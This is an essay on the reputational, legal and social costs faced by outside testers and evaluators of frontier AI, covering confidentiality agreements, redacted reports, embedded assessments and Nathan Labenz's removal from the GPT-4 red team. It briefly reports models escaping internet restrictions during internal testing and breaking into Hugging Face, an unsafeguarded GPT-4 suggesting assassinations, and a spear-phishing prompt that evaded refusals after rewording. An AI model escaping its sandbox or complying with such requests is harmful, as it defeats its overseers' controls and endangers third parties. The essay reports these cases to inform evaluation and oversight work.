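# Reputational, social and legal costs for outside testers of frontier AI

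## Who tests frontier AI from outside, and on what terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build. These companies test new models before releasing them, and often ask outsiders to test them too. An external tester is anyone who examines a company's model but isn't an employee of that company, whether or not the company invited them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on how OpenAI works with outside experts, gives two reasons for involving outsiders. They find problems that staff miss, and their involvement makes the results easier to believe.

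Outside testers may sign away the right to talk about what they saw, lose standing with colleagues or with an audience that dislikes AI companies, run into legal trouble, or not be asked back by the company. Some of these harms fall on a person, such as a researcher who loses an account. Others fall on an organisation, which can lose a contract, early access or its reputation for independence. Some affect both. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had singled out individuals at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

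That cost is documented, meaning that it happened to identifiable people. Many others are only feared, such as a lawsuit that a contract would permit but that no company has filed. Feared costs matter because someone who expects a lawsuit may keep quiet even if none would have come. But they are evidence of what testers expect, and only weak evidence of how companies behave. Most of what we know about both kinds comes from individual cases, the text of contracts, and testimony. These sources can establish that a cost exists and how it works, but not how often testers incur it.

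### The kinds of tester

An external red teamer is an outside individual who tries to make a model behave harmfully so that the company can fix it. OpenAI has used them since 2022, when it was preparing its image generator DALL·E 2. It hired about 50 academics and professionals to test GPT-4. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, published in the Financial Times. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent. He then used add-ons that fed it scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, and it suggested a place to make the agent. Roya Pakzad, who works on technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer, was the only African on the team.

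Evaluation organisations are outside bodies that assess models or company practices, usually with their own methods, and report what they find. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies' safety practices (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025), OpenAI listed several that had tested its o3 model. METR measured how well the model worked on its own and whether it gamed its tasks. Apollo Research looked for scheming and strategic deception, and Pattern Labs tested its hacking skills. The American and British governments' AI institutes also had early access.

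Sometimes an outside tester reviews the company's tests instead of running its own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so the company asked outsiders to criticise the method instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes changes it made as a result.

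An embedded evaluator belongs to an evaluation organisation but works inside the AI company, with access close to an employee's (how close is disputed). This arrangement dates only from 2026.

Bug-bounty participants earn a reward for each qualifying flaw they report. OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, covered ordinary security flaws in areas like logins and payments and excluded incorrect or malicious model output. More than 500 people signed up within days, according to Fortune (2023). Later bounties pay for getting around a model's safeguards.

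Two groups of testers focus less on danger. Early-access artists are artists, film-makers or musicians who try an unreleased creative tool. Preview reviewers are developers, writers or video makers who get a model before release and then comment on it publicly. The company can hope for publicity as well as feedback from both groups, and this exposes testers to public judgement in a way that a red teamer's private report doesn't. Some artists have used that publicity against the company. In 2024, a group with early access to OpenAI's video generator Sora opened it to the public in protest.

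Finally, some researchers test the publicly available product without being invited by the company. They remain free to publish their findings, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that people who independently evaluate a released model don't need its approval to do so. But because they don't have the company's permission to attack its product, they are more exposed to account bans and legal threats.

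### Pay and hours

The GPT-4 red teamers each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, the whole engagement paid roughly $1,000 to $4,000, which is welcome extra income for a professor or a lawyer but little compensation for a damaged reputation. OpenAI then set up a standing pool of experts, the Red Teaming Network, which took applications until December 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to pay members for each project and said they might work as little as five to ten hours a year.

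Some red teaming is now contract work. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers, offered $70 to $84 an hour in an undated listing titled *AI Safety Red Teamer*. It asked for at least five years' experience in a field such as cybersecurity, life sciences or investigative journalism, and warned that projects could end early. A second Mercor listing, *LLM Red Team Specialist*, offered $60 to $90 an hour for full-time work with an unnamed "leading AI lab". Both ranges are below the 2023 figure of $100, even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is loose because the 2023 figure comes from experts whom OpenAI hired for one model, while the newer ones come from an intermediary's adverts.

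Bounties pay more, but to fewer people. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward in its biology programme to $50,000. To win it, an applicant must be admitted to the programme and then find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that defeats the safeguards on every question in a forbidden set. The version that OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* announced that April used five biosafety questions. OpenAI decides whether to pay for partial success, so a participant can work for weeks and get nothing.

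OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some organisations decline the money. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is accepting no payment for its current work inside OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Refusing payment protects an evaluator's claim to independence, but the evaluator then needs another source of money to pay its staff.

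### One test, from invitation to release

OpenAI has described its procedure in some detail, so a test there is relatively easy to follow. Other companies' practices vary considerably. Elon Musk's company xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent pre-release testing for the model in question.

OpenAI's staff first set the priorities for a test by working out who might use the system to do what harm to whom. They then look for outside testers with expertise in those areas. For GPT-4 the priorities included natural science and cybersecurity, and for DALL·E 3 they included misleading images and bias. The testers can add to the list once they join.

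Testers can face problems as soon as they are invited. Ahmad and colleagues concede that red teamers often have research or business interests of their own, and that seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage, which their peers may resent. The company also decides who is invited back. OpenAI told members of its network not to expect a place on every project, and said it would emphasise new perspectives in later rounds. These policies are reasonable, but a tester who files a harsh report and then hears nothing can't tell whether the company is punishing them or simply rotating testers.

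OpenAI's outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal specified information, and the company reviews what they want to publish about the test. The limits on their free speech begin with these terms, even if no one enforces the agreement.

The company then chooses which version of the model the testers will see. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four:

- an early version without safeguards, which shows what the model can do at bottom but may be out of date by launch;
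- a version with some safeguards, such as training to refuse certain requests;
- a version with safeguards both in the model and in the software around it;
- the released product, which is the real thing, except that the public already has it.

For o3, evaluation organisations received early versions as well as launch candidates. Some access included "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had fell in the survey's "more than two weeks" band, with a cap on the number of queries. An organisation that signs its name to a conclusion reached that quickly risks its reputation, because other people will have months to find what it missed.

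Testers also receive instructions, which may describe the model and its known limits, explain the interface and list the risks that matter most to the company. Some campaigns let testers explore freely, while others prescribe the scenarios and the form of the answers.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that the hours testers spend thinking like an attacker can cause psychological harm and reduce productivity, especially for people from marginalised groups, and they recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. The work also raises legal concerns. White had OpenAI's permission when he searched for a nerve agent and someone to make it, but the same prompts would look alarming in the records of an uninvited researcher's ordinary account.

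Red teamers usually submit a structured record with the prompt, the model's output, the category of harm, a severity rating and notes on how they arrived at the rating. OpenAI's staff check each example against the company's policies, and where no policy applies they decide whether to write one. For DALL·E 3, staff had GPT-4 generate many more prompts based on the red teamers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model feeding the image generator had refused or sufficiently rewritten the bad requests. Good examples from a few hours of testing thus remain useful to the company after the tester has left, which makes credit for the work an issue.

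Companies and testers can also come into conflict when testers report their findings. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers and companies may disagree about what counts as safe or acceptable behaviour. The company makes that decision. A tester who keeps pressing an unwelcome finding may fear retaliation, which means being punished for findings or disclosures by losing access, funding or a contract, or by being sued.

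The public mostly learns about outside testing from the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators any summary of their work before release but has the final say over what the card contains. An organisation can therefore be named beside a shorter or milder account of its work than it would have written, and readers may take the name as approval.

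After release, testers' roles and opinions are often public. About a month after GPT-4 came out, some red teamers told Murgia on the record that they were worried about plug-ins, which connect the model to outside services. Others praised OpenAI's work, and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said it had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Preview reviewers face most of their risk after release, because readers and viewers can then try the model themselves and decide that the praise was wrong or was given in return for access.

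### The move inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside tests were often run on the final version of a model shortly before its release. Evaluators typically worked remotely, querying the model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). Such tests give little information about what a model does inside the company before anyone else has seen it. This gap became hard to ignore in mid-2026, when OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

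By then METR had already tried working more closely with a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days on site at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

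The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's staff will work there for six weeks from early December.

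OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

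Legislators and regulators are adding to the demand for outside scrutiny. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified external evaluators test their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.

Working inside a company brings new conditions, some for the evaluator's organisation and some for its staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the findings appear. That mostly affects what the organisation can publish and when. But OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who will work on site, and its protocol for embedded assessments covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which in other industries restrict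 where a person may work next. AI safety is a small field in which people move between companies and evaluators; one Anthropic employee had recently left for METR when Curi wrote about it. Such a restriction could stop an individual evaluator from taking a job, with no loss to the organisation.

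## Confidentiality agreements and control over what testers publish

An outsider usually has to sign an NDA before seeing an unreleased model. Companies routinely sign NDAs with suppliers and investors, and most cause no trouble. Testers have more at stake because they produce information about the model, and the NDA determines who controls that information.

### The clauses

An NDA begins by defining what is confidential, which can range from only the material the company has marked as secret to everything the tester learns, including the fact that a test is happening. Testers need to know whether their own findings count, because a broad definition covers both the prompts a red teamer writes and the answers the company's model produces. Under its internal rules, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved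 may know what an unreleased model can do, when the evaluation will happen or even which company built the model, and they refer to it by a codename.

A second clause limits what the tester may do with the information, normally to carrying out the test. This rules out common habits among researchers, like asking a friend in the field about a strange result. There may be exceptions for lawyers, or for colleagues who have signed the same terms.

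A tester's duty of confidentiality can end when the product is released, run for a fixed number of years or, for trade secrets, last as long as the information stays secret. When OpenAI announced its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told applicants that membership wouldn't stop them from publishing their own research, but that projects often came with NDAs or stayed confidential indefinitely. Even when an NDA ends on release, readers may have to take the tester's word for the results, because they can't repeat tests done on an early version that had no safeguards and was never released.

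If the contract requires the company's consent to publish, the company can block a report by refusing or by never replying. If the company has only a right to review and redact, the tester sends it a draft, the company has a set time to mark passages that reveal confidential information, and the tester publishes the rest. This right is weaker than a veto, but it gets closer to one as the definition of confidential information gets broader. The company may also be able to delay publication while it fixes a problem. Some contracts apply the same control to creative work. According to the artists who protested in 2024, OpenAI had to approve each Sora video before they could share it.

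NDAs normally exempt information that was already public, that the signer already knew or worked out independently, or that somebody else lawfully gave them. Courts can also compel disclosure. In the United States, a 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That does little for a tester who discovers that a model is dangerous but legal to release, which seems more likely than discovering a crime.

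If a tester breaks the agreement, the company can sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction, an order not to publish. The damage from a leaked fact about a model is hard to value in money, so contracts often have the signer agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, which makes an injunction easier to get. Paying a lawyer to answer one threatening letter could use up a red teamer's whole fee. But companies rarely need to go to court, because they can end the tester's access.

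### What silence costs a tester

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant. Suppose a red teamer reports five problems with a model, and the system card mentions only the two mildest. A tester who thinks the other three were the serious ones can't say so without revealing them. If users run into one of the three after release and ask how the outside experts missed it, the tester may not be allowed to say that they reported it months earlier. The tester also can't put the finding in a paper or describe it in a job application.

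Testers help readers a lot by saying what kind of material is missing from a report, even when the material itself stays secret. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before METR published it. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the cuts had changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document not meant as formal oversight. Readers still had to take METR's word about the effect of the cuts, but they knew what kind of material had been removed. A red teamer whose NDA covers the existence of the project can't tell readers what was withheld.

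### Why companies want control

Companies have better reasons for confidentiality than their critics sometimes allow. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power it uses and how it trains its models. Its solution is to show the information to outside evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

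The case for secrecy is strongest in bug bounties, because a universal jailbreak for biology questions is useful to anyone who wants to make a weapon, until the company repairs the safeguard. When OpenAI opened its biology bounty for GPT-5 in 2025, it put all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications under an NDA. Its 2023 bounty for ordinary security flaws had looser terms. Researchers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised them to publish, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

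The 90-day target follows a long-standing custom in computer security, where the person who finds a flaw waits for it to be fixed and then publishes, partly for the credit. The biology bounty comes with no expectation that findings will eventually be published. That makes some sense, because a software flaw disappears once it is patched, while a way around one model's safeguards may work on the next model or on a competitor's. But the NDA covers even findings that earn no prize, so a participant can go unpaid and still not be free to write about a partial success.

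Companies also worry that evaluators who work inside one company and then, a few months later, inside its competitor could accidentally carry ideas across. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The growth of a company's training runs, for example, would interest a competitor and would also help an outsider estimate how soon a dangerous model might arrive. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company cut such a figure to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. Reuters noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, which gives them a motive to protect secrets and to avoid embarrassment.

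### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

The fullest account of how confidentiality can cause problems for an individual tester comes from Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company, Waymark, makes video adverts with AI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Days later, Labenz published an essay about his time as a red teamer, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, in which he said he didn't think he had.

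In August 2022 OpenAI gave Waymark, a customer, a preview of the model that became GPT-4. Labenz was astonished. Within hours he was using the model instead of a search engine, and he told OpenAI's staff that he preferred it to seeing a doctor. The staff seemed unsure whether it would be much use in office work. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI put him on its red team.

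Labenz thought the project was poor. By his count, only half of its roughly 30 participants were engaged, and most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave hardly any direction or feedback. He heard that others were earning $100 an hour, but he never asked for money and received none. He tested the model for 80 hours a week for two months, almost entirely alone.

Labenz concluded that GPT-4 was close to expert level on many routine tasks but did not make real discoveries. For instance, it could write code that sent a chemical synthesis to an automated laboratory, but it could not find a new cancer drug. He had a helpful-only version, which tried to satisfy any request. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, with names and reasons. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but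 it still failed to refuse when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible.

He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he expected the good to outweigh the bad by a wide margin. But he told the company that it did not have the model under control, and that without advances in safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI thanked him for the feedback, but wouldn't tell him anything when he asked whether it had set conditions for the release and what it would do if later models proved uncontrollable.

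Labenz decided he had a duty to alert someone more senior. He asked a few friends in AI safety research for advice, and they suggested OpenAI's board, which included people they trusted to take the matter seriously. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. This shocked Labenz, who was only a customer and had already had access for more than two months.

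Labenz had also consulted another red teamer, who told OpenAI's staff about their conversation. The staff invited Labenz to a video call and removed him from the red team. He recalls them saying, "We've heard you're talking to people outside of OpenAI". When the board member looked into his concerns, the staff told her he was not to be trusted. She wrote to thank him for his feedback, said she had heard he was guilty of indiscretions, and told him she would handle the matter internally from then on.

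We know OpenAI's side of this only through Labenz, who does not name the board member or the other red teamer. Even by his account, OpenAI had some grounds for what it did. Rumours about GPT-4 were circulating that autumn, and none of his friends had heard a credible summary of what it could do until he gave them one. A company that wants to keep a product secret will regard this as a leak, whatever the motive. But Labenz had taken his questions to OpenAI first, and the board was part of OpenAI and responsible for overseeing it. If the red team's terms had named a senior person to hear testers' concerns, he might not have needed his friends' advice. OpenAI treated the matter as a question of whether Labenz had been discreet, which gave the board member a reason to stop listening to him about the model.

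Afterwards he thought about going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Over the following year he talked at length on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, about what GPT-4 could do, but did not mention his approach to the board or how his involvement had ended. He also kept quiet about a prompt that got the model to carry out spear-phishing, which means tricking a chosen person into giving away information. The prompt had worked on every version of GPT-4 until OpenAI's newest release, which refused the original wording but complied with a subtler one.

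Labenz doesn't blame a contract for this. He writes that he didn't want to popularise a criminal use of the model and worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. Later that month, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he added that there had never been a good moment to tell the story, because it would always have sounded like an attack on the company. He had also become more optimistic. Weeks after removing him, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a weaker model with much better safeguards than the red team had seen, and he took this as a sign that the company was being careful.

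He is documented to have lost his place on the red team and the board member's trust, but the further consequence he feared never came. He went on discussing OpenAI's products in public, and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, once messaged him about weaknesses he had pointed out in a new model. Still, fear of that consequence kept a working spear-phishing prompt out of public discussion for about a year, with no lawyer involved. He had more reason than most to stay on good terms with OpenAI because Waymark's business was built on AI models like OpenAI's.

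### What evaluation organisations have negotiated

An organisation like METR is in a better position than Labenz was, because it can employ lawyers and refuse a bad offer, and the company usually wants the organisation's name on the result. But METR's first pilots with AI companies were informal and under NDAs, with too little access for a proper evaluation. The terms have since improved, though not steadily.

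For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report itself, using only the non-public facts they had approved.

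METR examined the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports as well as the arguments. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of a report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers, and judged Anthropic's cuts on four criteria, including how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. This is a useful check, because a company has less reason to hide something merely embarrassing if it knows someone will grade its redactions. However, the reviewers for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of its report, although they saw five passages that the public couldn't, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

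METR has also used its freedom to criticize a developer. In May 2026 it reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that answers to such surveys are badly calibrated.

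By September 2026 both companies were promising evaluators more freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on October 13 Reuters reported that, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. One of the people described proposals to have employees watch evaluators work and to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

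Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that the two people said the companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, after both public promises. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that with new firms it keeps a right to review and sign off reports during a learning period. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may say when the cuts were large.

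These are anonymous accounts of a negotiation, and an opening position is weak evidence of what the final contract will contain. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that let evaluators publish even confidential details without the companies' consent, so at least some of the industry had accepted far more open terms. Still, the two sources describe companies asking in private for terms that did not match their public statements, and neither company flatly denied it. Anthropic's reply confirms that newcomers get worse terms. An organisation with no history at the company has to accept sign-off to get in, so it has the least freedom when it most needs to show that it is independent.

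The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026) describes the terms Anthropic announced for METR two days after the Reuters report. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified, so long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

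OpenAI's terms for its four embedded assessors followed in mid-November.

| | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Four assessors at OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Company veto | None | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |
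| What the assessor can say about cuts | Whether it considers them justified | That the cuts were large, as OpenAI told Reuters in October |

OpenAI can also ask testers to delay publication. This is normal for security flaws, but delaying a judgement about risk could do more harm, because companies now release models every few months and a warning about one model loses much of its value once the next is out.

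As written, METR's terms at Anthropic are better. An evaluator can cite a fixed list of categories in a dispute, whereas "confidential information" covers whatever the contract defines it to cover. The right to call a redaction unjustified also helps, because it exposes the company to criticism for cutting too much. How much these terms protect evaluators depends on how the companies apply them, and METR's were tested within three weeks.

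### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of how far AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. This matters because a company whose models do most of its research could improve them ever faster, leaving everyone else little time to react. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse the data.

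METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. AP (2026) led its story with the doubling.

Readers can examine part of the argument. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were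 too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

According to the redaction summary that opens METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The remaining evidence alone could support anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling.

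METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had seen measurements from several stages of training, the computing power devoted to each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. A sceptic would most want to read that analysis, because the doubling would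 be temporary if chips or data were about to run short, and otherwise might be followed by further acceleration.

Anthropic's redaction rights for this report also look wider than the ones it had announced in October. They covered any non-public information, while the October announcement described narrow categories. The most likely explanation is that METR's staff had begun work two months before the announcement, presumably under an earlier agreement. The October categories may also be less narrow than the published examples suggest. Anthropic's stated purpose for redactions, to avoid helping other developers, could justify removing almost any fact about how a company does research. It is hard for an evaluator to object to this purpose, because speeding up rivals would speed up the race, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one.

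Readers therefore have to trust METR to get from the public evidence to its conclusion. They need to believe that its staff understood the hidden data, weighed it fairly and would have reported a result that Anthropic disliked. Readers can't check whether the staff understood the data or weighed it fairly, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. A second team with the same data might have estimated 1.5 instead of about two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate of about two was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

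The evidence is better on whether METR would publish an unwelcome result. Its critical review in May suggests that it would, as does METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion piece published on the same day as the redacted report. In that piece, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

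METR also used its access to correct the public record. In August, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR had also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording wasn't false, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how much it left out, and an ordinary NDA would have stopped that person from mentioning it.

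This arrangement is risky for METR. If another researcher argues that the all-developer figure of 1.4 is the right one, METR may need the material Anthropic removed to give its best reply. If progress at Anthropic slows next year, people will remember that METR vouched for evidence nobody else could see, but they may forget the error bars. Some commentators already distrust METR because of its staff's ties to AI companies, and METR can't answer them by publishing the data. Anthropic bears less of this risk because it gets credit for giving METR access, while METR has to defend the estimate.

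Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had objected to this kind of reliance six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for auditing in the usual sense. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify. If the public sees only an evaluator's verdict, other researchers can't find the mistakes in it, and the field can't develop the standards that would make verdicts trustworthy.

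But the choice in November was probably between a redacted report and no report. Anthropic would not have shown METR its training data and forecasts if METR had been free to publish them. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. That view seems right for a single report. Cotra's objection gets stronger if redacted reports become the normal way for the public to learn about AI risk, since each one adds to what people must take on trust.

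Mowshowitz also urged Congress to look at the full version, and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then compare METR's conclusions with the evidence behind them, and METR would not have to break its agreement because the subpoena would go to Anthropic.

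## Credit, implied endorsement and doubts about independence

METR put its name to a conclusion after Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence for it. Individual testers take a similar but smaller risk when a company names them in a system card. They get public credit for work that an NDA may stop them from describing elsewhere, and the company can show that people who don't work for it examined the model before release. But if the model goes on to do harm, readers may ask why the testers didn't object, and the testers share the blame for a release they couldn't stop.

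### Names in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card, lists 41 outside red teamers in alphabetical order. A doctoral student or freelance consultant can point an employer to the list. Just before the names, OpenAI wrote that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies".

Testers can cite the disclaimer if a colleague accuses them of having approved GPT-4. But it is easy to miss between several pages of staff credits and the bibliography, and it doesn't include the testers' opinions. The list of testers includes Labenz, although OpenAI had removed him from the project and he had warned the company that it didn't have the model under control. It also includes Maarten Sap, who publicly praised part of OpenAI's safety work. Murgia reported that OpenAI had hired about 50 outside testers, so a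 few names seem to be missing, and readers can't tell whether those people wanted to be left off.

It is unclear how consistently later cards have kept the disclaimer, but OpenAI continued to name individuals. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names dozens of red teamers, one of them only as "Alexa W". Using a first name and an initial keeps a tester out of most web searches but still lets them claim credit if they want it.

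Full anonymity better protects testers from online critics, or from an employer who dislikes AI companies, but it leaves them nothing to put on a CV. It also makes conflicts of interest harder to find. If a company says that twenty independent experts tested its model but names none of them, nobody outside the company can check whether any of them used to work there or hoped to.

Naming outside testers lets others check them for conflicts of interest, which can be uncomfortable for the people named. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and the GPT-4o system card lists Hewitt as a contributor. Hewitt later co-wrote a report for Transluce on how models behave around mental health, and GPT-4o was one of the models it evaluated. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses this as an example of a conflict that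 the evaluators' own disclosure checklist would miss, but doesn't show that the earlier job affected the report. The consequence for Hewitt is mild, but the case shows that a credit can count against a tester two years later.

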